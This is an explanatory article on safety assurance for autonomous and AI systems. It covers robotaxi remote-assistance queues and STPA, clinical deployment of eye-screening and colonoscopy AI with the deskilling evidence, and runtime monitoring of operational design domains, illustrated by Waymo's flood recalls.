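| Normal evening | 100 | 50 | 1 request in 200 waits, for 1.5 seconds on average |
| Power cut, with a third of the extra requests removed | 130 | 65 | More than 4 in 10 wait, for 6 seconds on average |
| Power cut | 145 | 72.5 | The queue grows by 5 cars a minute |

The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. In the last row, 275 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, which is about how long Waymo took to suspend its service after the surge began. A car making a new request would then wait about two minutes for an answer. Demand has risen by less than half, but the wait has grown from almost nothing to long enough to block an intersection.

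The real delays could have been longer or shorter. Waiting cars send fewer new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but they also hold up traffic, which may cause other cars to ask for help. Waymo matches requests with assistants certified to handle them, so fewer than 70 people may have been able to answer questions about dark signals.

Staffing calculations go wrong when they assume that cars need help independently of one another. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) makes this assumption in calculating how many remote supervisors a fleet would need at motorway on-ramps. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary merging but not for a power cut, which gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators could support a national fleet in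 normal conditions, but that a widespread emergency could produce 147,000 simultaneous requests. These requests cluster, as the misses did in the taxiway example.

Hiring enough remote assistants for the busiest day would leave most of them idle on other days, but each assistant might be able to handle more than one car at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators guiding vehicles past roadworks, participants could manage two requests within certain limits and were more satisfied than with one. The limits depend on how long a vehicle can go without attention, which is shortest when it is blocking a junction.

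Reducing the number of requests may work better. Waymo now marks areas without power so that its cars send fewer requests there, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the table, removing a third of the extra requests is enough to stop the queue from growing. But a car that requests help less often must be right more often on its own. A company can also put fewer cars on the road. According to its letter to Markey, Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and reduces the availability of its robotaxis if necessary.

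In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is largely right, though the cars waited in the intersection by design. Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. For a robotaxi fleet, the safety case needs to state how many cars can request help at once before delays become dangerous, and what the company will do before requests reach that number.

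### People and machines in one control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from interactions like these. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when no part has failed. STPA treats software, drivers, assistants and managers as controllers. Each gives commands or advice, receives feedback and acts on a model of the situation that may be wrong.

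Analysts work in four steps:

1. They state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, with the commands that pass down and the feedback that returns.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They look for the reasons a controller might give an unsafe command, or why others might carry out a safe one badly.

In Austin, the loss to prevent is injury to a child, and the hazard is a car moving past a school bus while children may be crossing. The software controls the car's brakes and steering and gets feedback from cameras and other sensors. The remote assistant influences the software by responding to its queries, and sees the street through images the software sends. Waymo's managers control the assistants through training, staffing and performance targets. The managers' feedback includes samples of the assistants'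 work, citations and complaints from the school district.

STPA defines four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the assistant's answer and to the software's command to stay stopped.

| Problem | Assistant's answer | Command to stay stopped |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The car waits and may block an ambulance | The car never stops for the bus |
| Giving it creates a danger | "No" while the signals are active | The car stops where a fire engine needs to pass |
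| The timing is wrong | "No" is correct, but the bus driver switches on the signals before the car moves | The car stops only after it has reached the children |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single word | The car moves off while the stop arms are extended |

The last cell describes both the fault behind the recall and the event of 12 January. The command ended too soon both times, in the autumn because the software wrongly predicted that it was blocking the bus, and in January because the software accepted a wrong answer from the remote assistant. An engineer who started from the faulty prediction would have repaired it and might have stopped there. Starting from the unsafe command would have meant asking what else could end it early. The assistant's answer is an obvious candidate, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

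The fourth step would look for reasons why the assistant answered "No". The lights might have been hard to see in the images, or the question might have been unclear. The assistant may have seen other cars drive past and inferred that the bus was not loading. Time pressure may also have contributed, since Waymo measures assistants by both correctness and handling time, according to its letter to Markey. The NTSB has not established that any of these factors played a part, but engineers can reduce the risk from all of them without knowing which one did.

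Waymo could treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only causes a short delay. The software could keep the vehicle stopped after a "No" whenever its own cameras still detect flashing lights or an extended arm. Waymo could also require a second assistant to confirm the answer. That would double the work for each of these questions, which matters little if they are rare but could lengthen the queue in an emergency. A second assistant would also add less protection if both people saw the same poor image.

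STPA does not provide probabilities, so it cannot show whether such a remedy is sufficient. Developers have to measure how often assistants give a wrong "No", just as they measure a model's error rate. Waymo already trains its assistants with recorded events. It could mix recorded bus scenes, including some in which other cars drive past the bus, into their normal work without telling them which are tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, it would need about 3,000 independent tests without an error.

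## Medical AI: users, patients and clinics

Patients' safety depends partly on how well doctors and nurses catch errors in the output of medical software, a job much like that of Waymo's remote assistants. Medical regulators do not ask for an ODD, and the closest equivalent is the statement of intended use, in which a manufacturer says what a device is for, who uses it, on whom and where.

### Intended use as an operating domain

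In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program IDx-DR to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Its intended-use statement specified the condition, the patients, the users and one model of camera. Statements for other devices also specify a place, such as a hospital or the patient's home. Each item limits the device's intended use, like a row in the campus shuttle's ODD. If a clinic uses IDx-DR on children or with a different camera, the manufacturer's evidence no longer applies.

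A clinic can stay within all of these limits and still differ greatly from the one where the manufacturer tested the device:

| What the statement names | What can still vary |
|---|---|
| Condition: more than mild diabetic retinopathy | Other eye diseases in the same photograph |
| Patients: adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Their other illnesses, and how far they live from a specialist |
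| User: a health care provider | Training, and the number of patients waiting |
| Equipment: one model of camera | The speed of the internet connection |
| Place, if the statement names one: a clinic | How dark the room is |

The statement also doesn't cover what happens after an alert. Screening saves a patient's sight only if someone passes on the result, a specialist has a free appointment and the patient can get there. Instructions for use can fill some gaps, for instance by specifying a dark room, but a clinic may not have one.

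Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, takes a broader view of context that includes doctors' capacity to detect bias in a diagnosis and overreliance on technology to make up for staff shortages. Clinics often buy the software because they are short of staff, so a safety case should assume a shortage, even though no manufacturer would list one as a permitted condition.

### The same dose in different settings

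Hawkins and colleagues use an autonomous insulin pump as an example in the SACE guidance. The pump monitors a patient's blood sugar and can increase, decrease, maintain or stop the flow of insulin, the hormone that lowers it. Keeping the flow unchanged is also a decision, and in one hazardous scenario the pump does this even though it has correctly detected a rise in the patient's blood sugar.

In another example, the pump reduces the insulin without medical need while the patient's blood sugar is spiking, which may lead to hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar). Hawkins and colleagues judge that this could be fatal if the patient has other health problems or if no clinician notices the reduction. In car engineers' terms, the other health problems increase the severity, and the clinician's failure to notice makes the hazard less controllable.

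How high a patient's blood sugar rises after the pump makes a mistake depends on how often a clinician checks it. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 10 millimoles per litre when the mistake happens and then rises by 2 every hour. A nurse who checks every hour will find it at 12 or below. If the nurse checks every four hours, it may reach 18, and if nobody checks for eight hours overnight, it may reach 26, which is a medical emergency. An intended-use statement that says "for adults in hospital" would allow all three schedules.

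The nurse also needs the right information. If the pump has measured the blood sugar correctly but chosen the wrong dose, its screen shows a high reading that the nurse can act on. If the sensor is wrong, the screen shows the same wrong reading the pump used, and only a separate blood test will reveal the problem. As with the office robot, the pump's estimate of the blood sugar is not part of the hazardous scenario, but it determines whether a nurse who reads the screen can protect the patient.

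The patient may also be able to raise the alarm, but too much insulin can leave the patient, who is best placed to notice the error, confused or unconscious. A safety case for home use therefore needs an alarm that reaches someone else.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's experience in Thailand shows what can happen when a device suits its intended use but not the conditions of a working clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's software to screen for diabetic retinopathy. The clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

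Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retinal specialists, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's software identified signs of diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

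Google had trained the software on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold. Nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. It also had to upload each image, which was slow on poor connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

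Rejecting an unclear image is safer than guessing, so the threshold was a reasonable safeguard. The problem was that clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse had seen no sign of disease. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*. Anyone who stayed away, or who never made the second trip, could lose the benefit of screening.

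The share of patients affected by failed photographs can be larger than the share of photographs that fail. Suppose a visit requires one usable photograph of each eye and 20% of all photographs fail. If a patient's two photographs always succeed or fail together, 20% of patients need a referral. If they fail independently, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of patients do.

Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. Even at the lower figure, referring a fifth of them because of poor images would create 540,000 appointments, or 2,700 for each specialist, and add to the workload the software was supposed to reduce.

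Google changed the study's protocol so that specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of clinics automatically referring those patients. This was sensible because reading an image takes a specialist less time than an appointment and saves the patient a trip. The change did not alter the model or its accuracy. When the software worked well, it could help a great deal. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients alone, and a Google researcher called her "unstoppable" with the tool.

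### Later deployments

A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting vision-threatening disease, which is good evidence that the model worked on patients in real clinics. The 31.5% referral rate combines patients who had signs of disease, poor eyesight or images the system could not grade.

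Regional specialists also read every image as a precaution. The study therefore supports a safety case for software with specialist review much more strongly than one for software alone. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment on the study, describes its lessons about feasibility and the delivery of care as more valuable than its accuracy results, and identifies internet connections, cameras and access to follow-up care as remaining concerns.

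Poor image quality remains a problem. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. If this range reflects differences between clinics, a national average would not reliably indicate the rate at any one of them. The Hospitalist reports that primary care clinics at Temple University in the United States also produced many unusable images, partly because of problems with training and cameras. One proposed remedy is a robotic camera, which depends less on the operator's skill.

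In India, Duggal (2025) first validated three algorithms and then tested whether public clinics could use one of them. Google Research says that patients in its screening partnerships get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. That is a best case, and a clinic would also want to know how many images the software rejects and how many referred patients see a specialist.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

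A clinician who uses AI every day may also become a weaker safeguard. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The AI software marks possible polyps on the screen. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

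Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 in a randomised trial that switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to adjust to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

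| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations with an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas per examination went from 0.062 to 0.063. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

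Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and became less focused without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors scanned less of the screen when AI was on, as if waiting for it to mark something.

### Did the AI cause the fall?

The centres changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

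The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but had more men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects that some differences between the groups remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors look for polyps during withdrawal, and the time they take can strongly affect how many they find.

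The results with AI switched on give a further reason for doubt. Earlier randomised trials found that such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had before it was introduced. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had less time, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, with the AI adding about 3 points. If the doctors had become less attentive, the AI might have made up for only half of the loss. The table fits either explanation, but Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second. They add that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose performance it had already worsened.

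The five female doctors also account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Over the later examinations, this amounts to about 26 fewer detections for the women and 14 fewer for the men. Some of the drop could be chance, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and the researchers measured the share in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

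| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not contradict the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Their confidence interval is also consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

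*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called another group's results over three years "a reassuring signal", although Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve for other reasons over that time. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating. Their findings justify measuring how doctors perform without AI, but do not establish that AI made that performance worse.

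### The clinician as a safeguard

A safety case can rely on a clinician in two ways. It can claim that the doctor can carry on alone if the software fails or someone switches it off, and the Polish study bears directly on this claim. It can also claim that the doctor will notice a polyp that the software misses while it is running. The study did not measure that, and a doctor who performs well alone may still trust an unmarked screen too much.

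Both claims should be quantified, because a modest loss of skill can greatly increase the errors that remain. Suppose doctors catch 70% of the polyps that the software misses. If their detection falls by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the Polish study, they catch 56%. The share of these polyps that nobody catches rises from 30% to 44%, an increase of nearly half.

The software may still be worth having. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose with AI among doctors of every skill level, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas overall but miss more than before when the system is down. Its safety case should state how often outages occur and whether staff can postpone examinations until the software is working again.

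In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply redirect their attention to other tasks, such as inspecting hidden parts of the bowel. This becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

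These audits need a baseline from before the hospital introduces the software. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the hospital needs about 820 unaided examinations in each period. A busy centre could collect that many, but a single doctor might take years. The audits can therefore show that a department has become less reliable, but they will rarely identify which doctors need help. Simulated examinations with known polyps could identify those doctors sooner, provided that doctors behave in simulations as they do with patients.

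### US and European rules in late 2026

US rules require a manufacturer seeking clearance to state the device's intended use, including the diseases and, where appropriate, the patients it is meant for. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends studying users, their surroundings (including lighting, noise and distraction) and any task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It advises testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Such tests might have revealed the lighting problem in Thailand, but they are less likely to reveal a change in habits that takes months to develop.

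Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers seek authorisation for changes to a device before making them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes to a model, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan might cover retraining an eye-screening model on images from a second camera, but it could not cover adapting the model to detect a different disease.

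US law excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its advice. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, such as eye screening and polyp detection systems. For exempt software, the law relies on clinicians to check the advice but does not require evidence that they do it well.

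The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to document a device's intended purpose, users, patients and medical conditions. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of mistakes arising from the device's design and the place where it is used, taking account of users' training and experience. This requirement is binding, unlike the US guidance on human factors. For higher-risk devices, an independent assessor called a notified body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

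The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, but these do not yet apply to medical devices. Systems would have to be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment would not count as substantial modifications. Neither the EU nor the US requires hospitals to measure how well their doctors perform without the AI.

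## Recognising the limits of the domain and staying safe beyond them

An intended-use statement that restricts an eye-screening program to adults does not stop a nurse from using it on a child. The program could enforce the limit by asking for the patient's date of birth and refusing to continue if the patient is a child. Limits on rain or fog in a vehicle's ODD need enforcement too. Someone or something has to measure the fog, compare it with the limit and make the vehicle respond safely when the fog is too thick. If any of these steps is missing, the vehicle keeps driving in conditions where its safety case has no evidence.

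Stage 7 of the SACE guidance covers how a system stays safe outside its operating context. Hawkins and colleagues divide the top of a safety case into two claims, that the system is safe inside its operating context and that it remains sufficiently safe outside. They support the second with three smaller claims: the system recognises when it is leaving its ODM, has a strategy for staying safe outside, and stays safe whenever it crosses the boundary.

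### Hazards beyond the boundary

Engineers first describe the surroundings outside the ODM and look for hazards there. For example, a storm might blow a drone out to sea, where it loses contact with its base. Landing might be a sensible response to lost contact over a field, but not over water. Engineers can use STPA for this analysis, although they can only analyse conditions they have imagined. Much of what lies outside the ODM may be familiar. A car that leaves its domain because of snow still meets the same pedestrians on the same streets.

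A system can end up outside its operational design domain because a flash flood changes the road without warning, or because it recognises the boundary too late. The boundary may also be vague. For example, a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow may encounter sleet. Even if a system recognises the boundary immediately, there may be nobody to take over, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that continuing autonomously may then be the safest option.

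### Recognising the boundary

Many systems cannot measure their limits directly. In one SACE example, a car's ODM sets a maximum rainfall, and the car estimates rainfall with the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. It treats the wipers' switch to their rapid setting as the limit. Hawkins and colleagues accept this substitute because the wipers switch at a rainfall below the ODM's maximum. The reasoning is sound for rain, but it would not protect the car from a flood, since water can remain under a bridge after the rain stops.

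Engineers can also replace a complicated boundary with a simpler one that leaves a margin. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h might use a single limit of 12 km/h. If its sensor can read up to 2 km/h too low, the real wind at that limit is at most 14 km/h. But the simpler rule drops the limit on gusts, so engineers have to show that gusts above 20 km/h do not occur when the steady wind is below 12 km/h.

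Simplifying a domain's limits can be dangerous if the domain has a gap in the middle. Hawkins and colleagues describe a tumour-detection program trained only on data from patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A rule that accepted everyone from 40 to 85 would include a 55-year-old, even though the training data covered no one that age.

Near a boundary, a monitor may also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". If the wind hovers around 12 km/h, the drone could start and abandon its task every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different conditions for leaving the domain and returning to it. The drone might stop at 12 km/h and resume only after the wind has stayed below 10 km/h for five minutes.

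Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to examine four situations: approaching the domain's boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each one, the system might recognise the boundary too early or too late, detect it falsely, miss it, or keep its answer for too long or not long enough. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so engineers may also need simulation and analysis.

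### Crossing the boundary and choosing a strategy

The next step is to list the possible changes between autonomous and human control, both inside and outside the ODM. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. The ship might keep control after the channel narrows, or hand over in a wide stretch before the crew are ready. Taking a route with wider channels would avoid some of these changes.

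The guidance states in its table of transitions that switching to human control outside the ODM "should be safe". This is too optimistic without the condition that someone is ready to take over. The same guidance warns that drivers may need about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. A car at 100 km/h travels almost a kilometre in that time.

Engineers then define a minimum-risk strategy, which specifies what the system does outside its ODM. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise, but a car cannot change the weather, so it needs another response. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels towards the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and wait for commands.

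Engineers must also justify the strategy, because they decide which risks are acceptable but usually do not bear those risks themselves. Passengers and other road users bear most of the risk from an automated car. Finally, engineers must show that the system carries out the strategy. For a car that might meet a flood, they could drive it towards deep water on a test track, since driving on dry roads would not test the response.

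### Three checks that can disagree

A vehicle or aircraft with a machine-learning component can run three checks during operation. An ODD check compares measured conditions, such as altitude or rainfall, with their limits. An input check compares the data entering the model with its training data. An uncertainty check estimates the uncertainty in the model's output.

One method for the uncertainty check is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through a network several times and switches off a random selection of its internal units each time. If ten runs give probabilities between 0.2 and 0.9 that an image contains a person, the wide spread indicates that the prediction is uncertain. If all ten give about 0.02, the network predicts with little uncertainty that nobody is there, but it may still be wrong.

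These invented cases for an aircraft that looks for people on a landing pad show why one check cannot replace another:

| Situation | ODD check | Input check | Uncertainty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| In good weather, a dirty lens blurs the image, and the model confidently finds nobody | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The aircraft is too high and people look tiny, but the image is sharp and the model confidently finds nobody | Fail | Pass | Pass |
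| In normal conditions, a coat on the ground might be a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The model's two confident mistakes are more dangerous than its uncertainty about the coat, because a system that relied only on the model's uncertainty would land in both cases. All three checks can also pass when the model is wrong, for instance if a person's clothes match the concrete.

### Looking for people below an air taxi

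Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested an ODD check and an input check at the German Aerospace Center. They used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi, and a neural network searched images from its downward-facing camera for mannequins representing people. The network's ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and a mapped part of Cochstedt airport.

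The team made 12 flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. On six flights, they deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or at 15 metres per second, or by tilting the camera by 45 degrees. To measure the network's performance, they labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects to detect.

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of labelled objects that the network found) |
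|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The network missed nearly half of the objects over all flights, but only about one in eight within the limits. This is good evidence that the limits separate conditions where the network works fairly well from those where it does not. But the size of the improvement depends on the mix of test flights, half of which broke a limit on purpose. An operator whose aircraft rarely left the ODD would gain less from the check.

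The check also does not help the network find anyone. It discards images taken outside the limits, so the people in them no longer count as missed. During a real landing, a pilot or another sensor would still have to look for those people. This is especially important below the ODD's lower limit of 20 metres. An air taxi descending at 2 metres per second would spend its last ten seconds there, long enough for someone to walk onto the pad.

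For the input check, Torens and colleagues calculated each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its grey levels are) and quantity of edges. On the last flight, they covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape, which blurred the images. The drone's planned altitude, speed and camera angle were all within the ODD, so checking only those conditions would not have ruled out the images.

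The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the others, so a threshold of 0.05 would have separated them perfectly. The other three measures hardly changed, so a monitor that used only those would have missed the tape. The test covered only one severe kind of blur, and light haze or a few raindrops on the lens might produce values in between.

Torens and colleagues also compare images with the training data on several measures at once. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the measures vary together, and reject images whose distance exceeds a cutoff. The network should perform better on the images that pass a stricter cutoff, but the aircraft is then without a detector more often. The design gives the pilot a warning light and a count of images rejected in the last 30 seconds. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot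 during the tests, so the flights tested how well the system recognises its limits, but not whether it responds safely to them.

### Uncertainty combined with causes

Separate checks can disagree, which leaves open how the system should act. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes combining the checks into one confidence score. The paper's example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out and must not hit a pedestrian while moving.

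Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers analyse a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and list conditions that could contribute to it, including fog, a low sun, a wet surface and high speed.
2. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how these causes combine, and convert it into a Bayesian network. This is a set of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations or operating data can refine them.
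3. They add variables for the completeness of the training data, the model's uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, and the quality of testing.
4. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions, and the network calculates how much confidence the detector deserves.

Suppose that heavy rain alone gives the detector a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian and a low sun alone gives it a 20% chance. If either condition is enough to cause a miss and the two act independently, the chance of a miss when both are present is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. But a low sun on a wet surface can produce glare that is worse than either condition alone, so the experts would need to give this combination its own probability, and the accuracy of the score depends on such estimates.

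Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance rate the completeness of the data by the share of samples that show scenarios relevant to the safety goal. This measurement is also easy to misread. If 1% of the images show fog, doubling the dataset by adding only clear images would halve that share, even though the number of foggy images stays the same.

They implemented the method in Open-DSC, a program they present as a proof of concept. It shows that engineers can turn a hazard analysis into a score that a car can calculate while driving. To rely on the score, developers would also have to check it against real errors, for example by testing whether detectors with a score of 0.9 work about 90% of the time.

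The method can also learn ODD limits from simulated drives, but engineers should review them, as the published example shows. One rule puts the car outside its domain above about 44 km/h. Another, with the same limits on lighting, visibility and sun angle, puts it inside above about 57 km/h if there is not too much rain, so a car at 60 km/h in dry weather could satisfy both. A second pair of rules excludes the car when its own lights are bright and includes it when they are dim. These rules probably reflect accidental patterns in the simulations or omissions in the printed list, and an engineer should find out which before a car uses them.

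### A car that detected the flood

A vehicle must respond safely to a danger as well as recognise it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, Texas, as reported in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

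In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for what it described as a failure to stop for possibly impassable water on higher-speed roads. In SACE's terms, the car recognised the danger but had an unsafe strategy for dealing with it, so better detection would not have solved the problem. Slowing down makes a collision with a wall less severe, but a flood can still carry away a slow car.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Waymo owns all the cars and applied this interim remedy to them all that day. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, required the company to describe the permanent remedy, which was still in development, in an amended report.

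Narrowing the domain was a sensible first response because Waymo could do it within hours, without waiting for new driving software. But the restrictions only limited where and when the cars drove. They did not ensure that a car would stop if it still encountered a flood, so they could protect people only if Waymo predicted the flood or noticed it in time.

A storm in Atlanta exposed this weakness on 20 May. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, and that official alerts were only one of its sources. An AJC videographer's Waymo got stuck three times on one trip. The passenger said it entered one flooded road at normal speed, which suggests it may not have detected the water. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast could predict.

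Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, with San Antonio already offline, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*. The article says the software patch did not work. More precisely, the interim remedy had restricted the cars' operating conditions, but Atlanta's weather changed faster than Waymo applied the restrictions.

Some restrictions are much easier to enforce than others. Waymo, which had already paused freeway rides, also recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). A car can avoid freeways by consulting a map, but to avoid only the construction zones it needs up-to-date information about closures or must recognise signs and cones. After Waymo had made corrections, three of its cars entered an active construction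 closure on U.S. Route 101. California then banned its driverless cars from all freeways in November (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The broader limit excludes many miles that the cars could drive safely, but it does not depend on their ability to identify construction zones, which had failed.

### When stopping is dangerous

The vehicle should have come to a minimal risk condition at the edge of the water in San Antonio, but a stopped vehicle can also endanger people.

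On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of its cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the only passable lanes. Other drivers had to veer into deeper water to get around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

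The car on Oak Street avoided the water but shifted some of the risk to people outside the car. On Fell Street, company specialists needed half an hour to remotely move another stopped car into the right-hand lane. Its passenger was also exposed to the frustrated drivers behind. If water had been rising around the car, the wait would have become more dangerous the longer it lasted.

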